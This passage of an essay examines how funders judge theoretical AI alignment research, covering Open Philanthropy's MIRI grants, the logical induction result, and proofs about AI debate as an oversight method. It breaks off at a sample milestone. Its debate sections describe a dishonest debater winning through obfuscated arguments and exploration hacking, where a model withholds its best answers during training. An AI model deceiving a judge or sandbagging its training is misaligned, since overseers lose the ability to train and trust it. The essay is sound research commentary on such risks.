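Two of them would have changed. Open Philanthropy worried that its assessment of the research might be wrong, since few people were clearly qualified to judge it. It also thought the research might improve, and noted that MIRI thought highly of its logical induction result. Open Philanthropy remained very uncertain about that result until someone wrote it up.

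Most of the other reasons for the grant would have been the same. MIRI had been writing in depth about the problem of aligning AI with human values since at least 2001, when few others were, and the advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that it deserved some support for this. It had helped other researchers and organisations get started. Open Philanthropy expected the grant to bring more people into AI safety and to keep an unusually pessimistic view represented among them. MIRI had also begun a separate research programme on machine learning. Part of the money compensated MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review.

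Some of Open Philanthropy's reservations had nothing to do with theorems either. It believed MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made mainstream researchers more dismissive of AI risk, and it worried that MIRI had little contact with universities and little practical experience of machine learning.

The $500,000 grant was similar to what Open Philanthropy expected to give strong academic groups, but the funder explained that it did not consider MIRI's research alone to be equally valuable. The grant is therefore not evidence that experts endorsed the theorems. It was not a final rejection either, since Open Philanthropy renewed and increased its support in 2017 after a very positive review of logical induction.

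### What another funder should copy or change

The separate questions about difficulty, the obstacle and the result are worth copying. So is the request for predictions, which took little more than an email. Publishing the reviews and replies was also useful because it let outsiders see which criticisms MIRI had answered.

However, Soares drafted the replies after Open Philanthropy had decided on the grant, too late to affect the decision. By then he could explain in one paragraph why the simplest learning algorithm fails, and in another why arithmetic's axioms cause trouble for earlier methods. A funder should give authors a week or two to reply and let reviewers revise their answers before it decides. This would also show whether a criticism rests on a misunderstanding, which a single round of reviews can't do.

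Predictions of the reviews would be more informative if the funder asked for two sets, one assuming that the agenda is productive and one assuming that it is not. The ratio of the two probabilities given to a possible review estimates how much that review should count. An independent sceptic should also provide both sets, since applicants have a reason to claim in advance that a bad review would mean little. The reviewers should then choose from the same categories as the predictors.

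A funder should let the applicant submit related results together, and should have at least one reviewer read the full set. It could also pick another paper at random from the applicant's recent work, to see how far the applicant's selection differs from the applicant's usual output. Including a few papers from other research groups, with the names removed where possible, would help the funder tell whether a low rating reflects a poor paper or a severe reviewer.

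The choice of advisers is harder to improve. MIRI noted that all four had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper Open Philanthropy was interested in building on. The adviser who reviewed the unbounded-delays paper recommended work by Christiano and Steinhardt as more promising, but admitted that the list was very biased. Few people understood both AI risk and the mathematics, and most of them probably had their own research programmes. A funder can still rely on them to find a gap in an argument, but should be more careful with their rankings of rival approaches.

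If an applicant's best result is confidential, the funder can ask one or two outside experts to read it under a confidentiality agreement. If nobody has written it up, the funder can postpone part of the decision until somebody does. Open Philanthropy collected outside opinions on four papers but not on the result that soon mattered most, and a funder that takes neither step risks doing the same.

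Few grants justify 17 reviews and 100 hours of an officer's time. For a small grant, a funder could ask two outsiders to read a single paper and a one-page argument for its relevance, estimate how hard the result was, and explain how much the result would help if the problem were real. The authors should then have a chance to reply.

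## How much one strong result should change a grant: logical induction

MIRI published logical induction in September 2016. About a year later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million, seven and a half times the previous grant, partly because one expert had reviewed the new result very favourably.

### A market in unproved statements

The laws of probability describe a reasoner who has already worked out every consequence of what they know, so they don't allow uncertainty about a calculation you haven't done. If you haven't worked out the 87,653rd digit of π, you should put the chance that it is a 7 at about 10%. Under those laws, you can't. If the digit is a 7, this follows from arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. A statement can't be less probable than something that implies it, so you would have to be as sure of the digit as you are that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, you would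 have to give the claim a probability of 0.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) replaces those laws with a weaker requirement. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. Each day the reasoner posts prices and has to buy or sell at them. A separate process, such as a community of mathematicians, publishes a growing list of proofs.

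Traders try to profit from bad prices. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to choose its strategy for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. To value a trader's shares before anyone knows which statements are true, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every possible world, meaning every way of labelling statements true or false that fits the proofs published so far. A trader exploits the market if the set

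{value in world W of all its trades up to day *n* : any day *n*, any W that fits the proofs published by day *n*}

has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, the trader risks a limited amount and can gain without limit. Prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits them, and a reasoner with such prices is a logical inductor. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper on the same result, the exact meaning of "efficiently computable" is not crucial.

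For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share a day, and a proof appears on day 10. By day 9 the trader has spent $4.50 on shares that might still be worthless, the most it ever risks. From day 10 every share is worth $1, so the trader is $5 ahead that day and $500 ahead on day 1,000. A reasoner who never raises the price therefore fails the criterion.

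A trader can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the axioms prove that A or B is true but do not settle which. A trader buys 10 shares in A at 20 cents and 10 in B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the proof of "A or B" appears, the shares are worth at least $10 in every possible world. If the reasoner keeps offering these prices, the trader can repeat the purchase forever.

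### How the algorithm sets prices

The main theorem is that a computer program can satisfy the criterion for any such list of proofs. The program of Garrabrant and colleagues does the following on day *n*:

1. It takes the first *n* traders from a list that includes every efficiently computable trader.
2. It makes a copy of each trader for every budget of a whole number of dollars, and scales down any trade that could take a copy over its budget.
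3. It multiplies the trades of trader *k* with budget *b* by 2^−(k+b) and adds them all up to make one combined trader.
4. It searches for prices at which the combined trader's orders that day would gain at most 2^−n dollars in any world.

The budgets and weights keep the combined trader from ever losing more than $2. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, a copy with a large enough budget could too. That copy's gains would still grow without limit after the program multiplied them by a fixed weight, so the combined trader would also exploit the market. But the combined trader gains less than ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = $1 in total (step 4). Therefore no trader on the list can exploit the market.

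Step 4 works only because Garrabrant and colleagues require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. Consider the statement "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents". If traders could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell otherwise, they would trade at every price. A trader with continuous orders who buys at one price and sells at another must trade nothing at some price in between.

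Logical induction is roughly the kind of result Yudkowsky had said to look for, because its central idea is simple even though the full proofs fill dozens of pages.

### What follows from the criterion

| Theorem | What it guarantees |
|---|---|
| Convergence and coherence | Every price settles down, and the final prices obey the laws of probability. |
| Provability induction | If a program can quickly write out a list of provable statements, the price of the *n*th statement on day *n* approaches $1. |
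| Pseudorandom frequencies | If a share *p* of the statements on such a list are true, and no efficient method can pick out which, the price of the *n*th statement on day *n* approaches *p*. |
| Non-dogmatism | If the axioms neither prove nor refute a statement, its final price is above 0 and below $1. |
| Calibration | About 80% of the statements priced near 80 cents are true in the long run, if that percentage settles down. |
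| Self-trust | The reasoner expects its later prices to be reliable, except on certain paradoxical statements. |

The proofs mostly describe a trader that would get rich if the theorem were false. For example, if the price of an undecidable statement fell towards zero, which non-dogmatism rules out, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents or less, another at 25 cents or less, another at 12.5 cents or less, and so on. It would spend at most $1 in total and own more and more shares, each worth $1 in some possible world.

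Provability induction lets the reasoner become confident in statements before they are proved. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. Running the program on a particular input would prove it for that input, but might take a million years. The reasoner's price for "the output on input *n* is 0, 1 or 2" will still be close to $1 on day *n*, once *n* is large enough.

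When its condition fails, the calibration theorem guarantees only that the reasoner's record keeps returning to about the right percentage. If statements come in ever-larger batches that are true or false together, like the coin tosses in the unbounded-delays paper, the reasoner may sensibly price each at 50 cents and still have a terrible record after a long batch of true ones.

The self-trust theorem states roughly that

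E_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p, with an error that shrinks to zero

where E_now is today's expectation and P_later is a future price. If the reasoner assumes that it will later price φ above 95 cents, then it already expects φ to be true with a probability of at least about 95%. Agents that rely on proofs cannot trust equally strong successors in this way because of the Löbian obstacle. A logical inductor avoids the paradoxes of self-reference much as probabilistic reflection does, by being slightly imprecise about its own probabilities. But the theorem is about beliefs, so it does not show that an agent could safely let a successor act.

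Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that people have wanted from such a reasoner, and their algorithm has 12 of them. They designed it for only two, computability and resistance to exploitation, and the other ten follow. Steinhardt thought a good definition should support a rich theory, and by that standard this one does very well. Garrabrant and colleagues chose which properties to list, but philosophers and logicians proposed several of them in the 1950s and 1960s, so those can't have been devised to favor MIRI's algorithm.

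### What the theorems leave open

None of these guarantees limits how long a logical inductor can take to meet it. A logical inductor would still satisfy the criterion if its prices for the first million days were nonsense, because no trader can make unlimited gains in a finite number of days.

Also, no program can take any provable statement and any level below $1, such as 99 cents, and give a date after which the statement's price stays above that level. If one could, we could find out whether any statement is provable by running two searches at once, one for a proof and one for a day on which the price is too low for a provable statement. If the statement is provable, the first search succeeds. If not, its price does not converge to $1, so the second eventually succeeds. But logicians have shown that no program can decide provability for a theory that can describe computer programs. This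 does not rule out useful dates for narrower classes of statements, but *Logical Induction* does not supply any.

The algorithm is also extremely slow, and nobody can direct it to a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture. MIRI's announcement of the paper called it "computable (though inefficient)", which was more accurate than some of MIRI's publicity for the earlier work. "Logical Induction" states that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use" and compares them with Solomonoff induction. Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, but many practical methods use the same basic idea of combining many predictors and giving more weight to the accurate ones. The researchers hoped that engineers would one day relate practical methods for reasoning about programs to an ideal known to behave well.

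### Dewey's assessment

The argument that logical induction is relevant therefore depends on whether ideals of this kind help people build safe AI. In 2017, a few months before the new grant, Dewey published his assessment of highly reliable agent design as a whole. He described it as a snapshot of his views and thought parts of it were very likely mistaken.

He wrote "25%?" in the heading of his section on whether the work would apply to advanced AI. He gave about 20% to the more specific claim that a mature version would significantly help people build aligned AI by the time anyone could build advanced AI. That estimate took into account that few AI researchers supported the work, and it assumed that relatively little other alignment research would be done. Once he counted other research, his estimate fell to about 10%, which he thought was the figure that mattered for decisions.

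The 20% and 10% figures assume that the theory becomes highly mature. If a funder thinks there is a 30% chance of that, the overall chance of significant help is 3%. A result like logical induction mostly affects the 30% estimate, because it shows that at least one part of the theory can be found.

Dewey's main doubt was whether the research would apply to real AI systems. He knew of no case where a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real one. Two very accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered this a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI was aiming for. He also expected that relating modern systems to such descriptions would be extremely difficult. Even if a neural network could be described as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, that might not help anyone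 understand how the network works or fails. An approximation fast enough to use might also lose the properties that made the ideal attractive.

His second reservation was the lack of supporters. He considered whether MIRI's unusual style had put people off, but some reviewers had admired the HOL paper and most had described MIRI's work accurately, which suggested they had understood it. He also gave a counterexample to his own argument. He was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant step forward in philosophy, yet few professional philosophers supported it.

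Finally, Dewey thought it more promising to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an idea he took largely from Christiano. He argued that such a system would not need to imitate people perfectly, because it could learn to recognise unfamiliar situations and ask for help, and even a vague understanding of people would include the fact that they do not want it to kill them. He put "75%?" in the heading of that section and called his arguments there pretty loose.

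Soares replied that Dewey had summarised MIRI's case well, but that the case was mainly about small early mistakes that make a system very hard to align later. He compared them to a choice made by the designers of the programming language C in the early 1970s. They marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length, and this still causes many security problems. He did not expect anyone to prove a whole AI system safe, and thought that most serious design flaws would stop a system from working.

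He also thought AIXI was a poor test of whether theory is useful, since it mostly combined ideas the field already had. He considered the work of Bayes, Shannon and Turing a better comparison. Bayesian arguments help researchers design and justify machine learning methods, and he expected a good account of logical uncertainty to help in a similar way.

When Dewey asked which failures the research would prevent, MIRI answered that open problems usually don't correspond simply to particular kinds of failure, and that better understanding should help with many failures at once. That is a reasonable description of basic research, but it makes it hard for a funder to tell whether the research is helping. Bayes, Shannon and Turing are famous because their theories turned out to be useful, so a fair comparison would also include the elegant theories that did not turn out to be useful.

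### The October 2017 grant

Despite his 10% estimate, Dewey wanted Open Philanthropy to support enough of this work to keep learning whether it would apply to advanced AI, partly because few others would fund it. But he expected the work to bring fewer people into AI safety than other research would. He also thought MIRI was already about the right size, and he was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

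In October, Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years for general support, or $1.25 million a year. This was close to the $1.5 million a year that Open Philanthropy had considered and decided against in 2016. It wanted to cover about half of MIRI's budget, so it could follow Dewey's advice on size while paying a much larger share of the cost.

Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for the increase. The first was the review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety, and whom the field generally and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers regarded as outstanding. It had not previously found anyone with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. The second reason was that it had made several more grants in AI safety, so a large grant to MIRI would no longer look like such a strong endorsement.

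Open Philanthropy also wrote that, on balance, its advisers' opinions and arguments still left it sceptical of the value of MIRI's research. The review had persuaded it only that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", given how different it was from other work on AI safety. It would not normally have made such a grant to a lab based on one review, but it already valued MIRI's history, distinctive views and thoughtfulness about AI risk.

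The size of the increase is therefore a poor measure of how much the theorem changed the funder's mind. If the worry about signalling had reduced the 2016 grant, part of the increase would have been justified even without new mathematics.

### What one favourable review was worth

The review was strong evidence that MIRI could produce high-quality technical work. Open Philanthropy had found this hard to judge in 2016, but an outstanding researcher in a neighbouring field is well placed to do so.

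It was also some evidence against Dewey's second reservation, since a single supporter of this standing shows that an expert can understand the work and still find it exciting. Its weight depends on how many people the funder asked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert has a 15% chance of being very excited if the agenda is valuable and a 5% chance if it is not. If the funder asks one expert and that expert is excited, the likelihood ratio is 3, and a credence of 10% rises to 25%. But if the funder asks ten experts and exactly one is excited, the other nine opinions count as evidence against the agenda, so the ratio is only about 1.1 and the credence rises to about 11%.

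Open Philanthropy did not say how many people it had asked about logical induction. The earlier reviewers should not simply count among the nine, since they had read different and weaker papers. But some of their doubts were about the whole agenda and still applied.

The review was much weaker evidence about applicability. A machine learning expert may have a better idea than most of how a theory could influence practice, but the theorem gave this reviewer nothing to test. If the reviewer admired the definition and proofs, a funder should raise its estimate that the theory can mature, but leave the 25% nearly unchanged unless the reviewer also explained how engineers might use the theory.

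### Paying for a small chance

A funder can reasonably support research that it expects to fail if success would be valuable enough. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a funder already supports an approach with a 50% chance of making advanced AI safe. A second team working on the same approach would raise this to 52%. A different approach has only a 5% chance of working, but it is just as likely to work when the first one fails, so funding it would raise the overall chance of success to 52.5%. The unlikely approach is slightly better value, which is why it mattered to Open Philanthropy that MIRI's work was so different.

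This argument is easy to abuse, since almost any project has some chance of being extremely valuable. If the chance were 1% instead of 5%, the total would be 50.5% and the second team would be the better choice. Nobody can measure such small probabilities directly, so a funder needs evidence that the chance is 5% rather than 1%. Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for a nontrivial chance had become "much more robust" after the review. Because applicants can always tell a story about a large benefit, a funder should pay more when an independent expert of this quality, with nothing to gain from the grant, finds the work exciting. A funder who trusted its own estimates completely would not pay more for a firmer estimate with the same average.

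### After the grant

Theorists have continued to use the idea. Abram Demski, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer published a related theory in 2023 for agents that have to make decisions, including bets on distant digits of π. Roughly, their agent keeps testing every efficiently computable hypothesis about which choices will bring high rewards, and follows the ones that prove reliable. The theory addresses a gap in logical induction, which assigns probabilities but does not choose actions.

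Theorists still disagree about whether it helps to start from an ideal. Richard Ngo doubted that perfect rationality is a coherent idea, and compared studying it to looking for the theory of evolution by imagining organisms with infinitely many offspring. Demski replied that logical induction moves away from perfect rationality, since its main contribution is to describe reasoners with limited computing power. He is right about the purpose of the criterion, but he conceded that the algorithm still needs massive computing power.

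Logical induction does not seem to have changed how companies build AI. Today's most capable systems are large trained neural networks, and no leading developer appears to use a logical inductor to design or check them.

MIRI gradually moved away from this research. In 2018 it announced that it had been putting much of its effort into newer projects that involved more engineering, and would keep most of the results private. In late 2020 it reported that these projects had not gone well enough to continue as planned. In January 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of research, saying that alignment research now seemed extremely unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe. Resolution's new team has since taken up the older work.

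The lack of a large benefit is only weak evidence about whether the 2017 grant was a mistake. Suppose one person thought in 2017 that the research had a 10% chance of a large benefit, and another thought 1%. The first person then put the chance of no large benefit at 90%, and the second put it at 99%. An observer who started with 50% confidence in each view would now have about 48% confidence in the first.

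How AI developed is more relevant to Dewey's 25%. Open Philanthropy's advisers had agreed in 2016 that MIRI's agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, and progress since then has made that scenario much more likely. A funder could have given this risk more weight in 2017 without learning anything more about logical induction. MIRI's own explanation is mainly about time, so it leaves open whether a mature theory would have been useful. But a funder who needed the theory before advanced AI arrived would also count a good theory that came too late as a failure.

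Dewey had said that the evidence most likely to raise his estimate would be an attempt to apply a complete axiomatic description to a problem in a real AI system. Open Philanthropy gave the grant as general support, mostly for salaries, and did not make it conditional on such an attempt.

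## Setting theorem targets before the money is spent

A funder should write into the grant agreement the statement to be proved, the assumptions the proof may use, the assumption the team will try to weaken next, and a measurement that would connect the result to a real system. The funder should also specify what it will conclude if the team disproves the statement or gets stuck. With these terms agreed in advance, the team can't later present whatever it proved as the goal, and the funder can't dismiss a result because of an assumption it accepted at the start.

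### What funders ask for now

UK AISI already publishes targets of this kind. One of its listed problems concerns a proof that relies on an exponential-time algorithm. UK AISI thinks this reliance is probably unavoidable, and asks researchers to "prove the claim, or find a counterexample". It finds such problems by sketching a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, and looking for gaps. According to its research agenda, many of these gaps should be well-defined problems in existing fields such as theoretical computer science, so it can pay specialists who have never worked on alignment to solve them.

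The money comes through the Alignment Project, which UK AISI launched in July 2025 as a £15 million fund. The first round awarded over £27 million, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. In the first stage, applicants had 500 words to describe the problem and another 500 for deliverables and a timeline. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria for this stage: the proposal should be relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and the team and its budget should be likely to deliver. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to write a full application with help from an expert called a Research Sponsor, and a separate panel assessed it. The guidance mentions "pre-defined selection criteria" for this second stage but doesn't list them, and each funder in the coalition can score applications by its own criteria.

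UK AISI pays grantees monthly in arrears, once they submit milestone reports, and checks at the end of the grant whether they met all the agreed outcomes. None of the five published criteria mentions a theorem's assumptions, but the descriptions of the research areas do. In *Learning Theory*, UK AISI asks for guarantees about agents that can run on the hardware that companies use for their largest models, rather than about theoretical stand-ins such as Solomonoff inductors.

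The programme has since paused. In March 2026, UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* told applicants to expect a new round that summer, but by August UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026. UK AISI still expects to run other academic grant programmes.

ARIA, the British research agency behind the Safeguarded AI programme and the 15 mathematics projects mentioned earlier, belongs to the Alignment Project's coalition and may therefore have scored its applications separately. In 2025 Coefficient Giving required theorists to check their claims against real networks, a condition that could easily be written into a milestone. It funds both Resolution and the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, whose grant supported a researcher who helped correct one of the debate theorems below.

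### Debate with unlimited computing power

In debate, two AI systems argue about a question and a human decides who won. Developers would train both systems to win, in the hope that telling the truth is the best way to do so. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proved that a polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. Polynomial time means that the number of steps the judge takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, even if it needs exponentially many steps.

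Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 10¹⁰⁰. Debater A gives an answer, and debater B disputes it. A splits the range in half and gives a count for each half. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong, so B chooses a half with a wrong count and A splits it again. After about 333 rounds only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

The judge has little to do, but the debaters must know the right count for every range that comes up. The best algorithm that Irving and his co-authors cite would need roughly 10⁵⁰ steps for the whole range. The theorem assumes that the debaters have enough computing power.

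Real debaters have limited computing power, and a liar can exploit this. Let x be the product of two enormous primes. A quick test shows that x is not prime but does not reveal its factors. Debater A falsely claims that x is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor of x. Both debaters know that one of these claims is false, but debater B can find it only by factoring x. Much of the world's encryption relies on this being too hard to do in practice, so B cannot identify the false claim and A wins.

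Beth Barnes described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem, which had come up in OpenAI experiments where people debated each other. UK AISI cites those experiments as a reason to test debate on people while AI systems are not yet good enough to follow the rules.

### Doubly efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed the assumption that an honest debater has unlimited computing power. In its protocols, the honest side needs only polynomial time, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. The paper treats human judgement as an oracle, which answers questions without revealing how it works.

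Their simplest protocol uses cross-examination, in which the judge and the debaters can question separate copies of each debater. Debater A writes out a complete argument, debater B points to one step, and a human checks only that step. If the argument has T steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to about T log T, but the number of questions the human must answer doesn't grow with T.

This requires an argument that a person could in principle check from beginning to end, so the theorem covers fewer problems than the one from 2018. It also assumes that the debaters can accurately predict what a person would say about any step.

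Another theorem in the 2023 paper allows for people who do not always give the same answer to the same question. It adds the assumption that if the probability of each human answer changes by at most some small amount, the probability of the final result changes by at most K times that amount. The side that is right then wins at least 60% of the time, and the number of human answers used is proportional to K².

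A funder who sets "a constant number of human judgements" as a target should ask for the constant, because it can be very large. If K is 1, the judge in the published protocol must notice when A's stated probability for a single step is wrong by 1/600, and does so by collecting 192 × 150² × log 100 human answers, or about 20 million. Constants in proofs of this kind are often much larger than necessary, and those in the paper's Lean version are different.

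### Prover–estimator debate

Writing out every step of a long argument takes a lot of computation. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to splitting a claim into parts and following only one of them, but changes what the second debater does.

The first debater, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. The second, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, says whether the probability is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in turn. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim directly. The prover gains if it was right about the direction of the estimator's errors and loses if it was wrong, and later rounds count for more.

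The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which, so the estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides a flaw the same way in the next round, the error is about one point, so the prover gains very little by doing this.

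The protocol requires a new assumption, stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has probability at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has probability at most ρ × ε of being wrong. For a chain of ten steps that must all hold, ρ is 10. For a majority vote among studies, two thirds of which support the conclusion, ρ is 4 however many studies there are. The protocol is therefore better suited to conclusions that rest on a lot of evidence than to long mathematical proofs. A prover that can find only unstable arguments will tend to lose even when it is right. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors consider this the safer kind of mistake.

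The main theorem has two parts. If the prover knows the answer to every subclaim and its argument is stable, it can expect a payoff of at least

1/ρ^(d+1)

where d is the number of times it splits a claim. On the other hand, whatever strategy the prover uses, some estimator can keep its average payoff down to

(share of questions it answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η

where η can be as small as we like if the estimator is large enough. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, a prover that is always right can get 1/4,096 on average, while one that is right 90% of the time gets at most 0.9/4,096 plus η.

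The bound on the estimator's size grows with 2^(3q)/η², where q is the number of subclaims in each round. Each additional subclaim therefore multiplies the bound by about eight, and with ten subclaims the factor 2^(3q) alone is about a billion. But stability usually comes from having many subclaims as evidence. UK AISI asks researchers to remove one of the factors in this bound or show that the bound is the best possible.

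The main theorem was wrong in an earlier version because of how it defined stability. Three other researchers, including Jiawei Li, who had support from Aaronson's grant, found and fixed the error and became co-authors. The July 2026 revision contains the corrected definition. UK AISI's list had included the question of whether there was a better definition of stability, so people checking a proof supplied part of the answer.

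### Removing the second debater

Debate needs two AI systems of similar ability, at least one of which is truthful. With support from the Alignment Project, Chen, Kalai and Xi worked on protocols that need only one system (*How to Avoid Debate*, 2026). Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had proved in 2025 that no efficient single-prover method can verify all computations that consult an oracle, so these protocols cannot work for every computation. If the result depends on every one of the oracle's answers, someone has to check them all.

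Chen and colleagues therefore assume one of two kinds of structure. In the first, the computation is robust, so its result stays the same even if a small share of the oracle's answers are wrong. The prover commits to all the answers in advance, and the judge checks a random sample. If the result stays the same with up to 1% of the answers wrong, a cheating prover has to falsify more than 1%, and 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false answer. In the second, the oracle is a polynomial of low degree, and the judge needs to ask it only one question. Engineers can extend a database into such a polynomial, but the judge may have to ask about points that correspond to no real entry, which makes no sense if the oracle is a person.

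| Protocol | Assumption removed | Assumption added |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, 2018 | The judge can solve the problem alone. | Both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. |
| Doubly efficient debate, 2023 | The honest debater has unlimited computing power. | A person could check a complete written argument, and small differences in judgement do not add up. |
| Prover–estimator debate, 2025 | The debaters write out the whole argument. | The prover can find a stable argument, and the estimator has more computing power than the prover. |
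| Single-prover verification, 2026 | There are two well-matched debaters. | The result survives some wrong answers, or the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. |

A funder can't measure progress here by counting the assumptions removed, since each theorem also adds at least one. The changes still look worthwhile because they replace unlimited computing power, which nobody will ever have, with assumptions that people can investigate. They can look for tasks with checkable arguments or plentiful evidence and measure how common those tasks are.

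### From the theorems to trained models

None of these theorems proves that training a real model will make it honest. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out four claims that a developer would have to defend:

1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At such an equilibrium, the system rarely makes mistakes.
3. The error rate will not rise too far during deployment.
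4. The remaining errors cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The debate theorems address only the second claim, and under demanding conditions. The 2025 paper uses an equilibrium in which the prover chooses a strategy, the estimator responds as well as it can, and the prover could not have gained noticeably by choosing a different strategy. Suppose again that ρ = 4 and d = 5, and that a funder wants the theorem to guarantee that the prover is right on more than 90% of questions. The prover's knowledge and the stability of its arguments may then each fail on at most about one question in 200,000. Training must also end within about 0.000005 of an exact equilibrium, although the final round of a single debate can change the payoff by as much as 1.

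The theorem also doesn't provide a way to train the estimator. Its proof constructs one by repeatedly correcting it against the true answers, and finding those answers would take exponential time. Another problem is exploration hacking, in which a model withholds its best answers during training so that training cannot reinforce them. Training might then settle far from the theorem's equilibrium.

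Experiments have so far mostly tested whether debate helps a judge at all. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that it did not help people answer hard questions about short stories. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that it did help with questions from the same collection. They attributed the difference to longer debates and to judges who couldn't read the story but could ask questions. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), language models trained to debate copies of themselves helped judges reach more accurate verdicts.

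These results are encouraging for debate in general, but they do not test the assumptions the 2025 theorem added. In 2025, UK AISI still listed as open questions whether small changes to subclaims overturn conclusions in practice and whether obfuscated arguments appear in debates between AI systems. Chen and colleagues also left the question of which realistic tasks are robust to future work.

### How a team can meet a target too easily

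A team that has to meet a target has a reason to propose an easy one. Cheap AI-written proofs make this more tempting.

Suppose a grant agreement asks for "a version of the prover–estimator theorem without the stability assumption". The existing theorem already implies this ambitious-sounding result. Every argument with q subclaims is q-stable, because the chance that at least one subclaim is wrong is at most q times the chance for each. The team can replace ρ with q and drop the assumption. With ten subclaims and d = 5, this reduces the honest prover's guaranteed payoff from 1/4,096 to 1/1,000,000, which would be almost useless for training.

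The funding agreement should fix the theorem's assumptions and the numbers in its conclusion, and name a few cases the theorem has to cover, including one that existing theorems do not. Before anybody signs, the funder can pay an outside specialist to spend a day trying to prove or refute the statement, with an AI prover if possible. If the specialist manages either, the target was too easy. The team can also write the definitions and the statement in Lean at the start, so that any later change is visible.

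Research Sponsors could help with this, since they already spend four weeks improving the application. But a funder's experts have preferences too. Geoffrey Irving co-wrote the 2018, 2023 and 2025 papers and was chief scientist at UK AISI, which then published ten problems about improving debate. He probably knew better than almost anyone which assumptions were weakest, but someone with a smaller stake in debate should help decide how much of the money goes to it.

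### Disproofs and stalled proofs

If the team disproves the target statement, the funder should usually count the milestone as met. For example, if the team proved that the estimator's size must grow exponentially with the number of subclaims, funders would know to stop paying for work on smaller estimators and look for tasks that need few subclaims. Similarly, Chen and colleagues learned from the impossibility result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that they needed to assume some extra structure.

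A stalled proof is much weaker evidence against the target statement than a counterexample. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder is 70% confident that the statement is true. In a year, the team would have a 50% chance of proving it if it is true and a 30% chance of finding a counterexample if it is false. If the team finds neither, the funder's confidence should fall only to about 63%. The funder would have learned more about how hard the problem is than about whether the statement is true.

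The team should then submit any special cases it has proved, identify the exact step where the general proof fails, and say whether the target would settle a famous open problem. If it would, the funder probably set the wrong target. UK AISI's payment rule fits this approach because monthly payments depend on submitting reports. Paying only for finished proofs would encourage teams to propose theorems they had already proved in private.

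### The case against fixed targets

Researchers on foundational questions often do not know what theorem they are looking for. MIRI was working on two separate problems when it found logical induction, and a milestone for either one might have discouraged the researchers from combining them.

The history of debate is a better example of how a reasonable target can leave out the more important result. After 2018, a funder might have asked for a protocol that could handle problems beyond PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano achieved this in 2020 with cross-examination, which extended debate to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions take exponentially long to check. That same year, Barnes described obfuscated arguments, which nobody had set out to find and which changed the later theorems more than the extension to NEXP did. A grant that paid only for the larger class would not have covered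 that discovery.

Another objection, from a commenter on UK AISI's agenda, is that some concepts, such as systematic human error, may be too broad to define first and use afterwards. The agenda's side replied by suggesting a narrower assumption, that people answer some unknown small share of questions wrongly. A protocol could then look for cases where such errors would change the result, and report that it is uncertain. The agenda's side conceded that this still assumes a lot about people, but it does turn part of a vague problem into something a theorem could address.

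Fixed targets therefore suit work like the debate series, where researchers already agree on the definitions and know which assumptions are weak. For foundational work, a funder and a team can agree on a question and a date by which the team will propose a target. The team should be free to change the question if it explains in a page what it learned. UK AISI leaves some room for this by inviting proposals outside its listed problems, and it asks for "moonshots" in one of its headings. But the Alignment Project also asked every applicant for deliverables and a timeline, which may put off people who cannot honestly provide them.

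### A sample milestone

This milestone is for an imaginary one-year grant to improve the 2025 theorem. All numbers that do not come from that theorem are invented.

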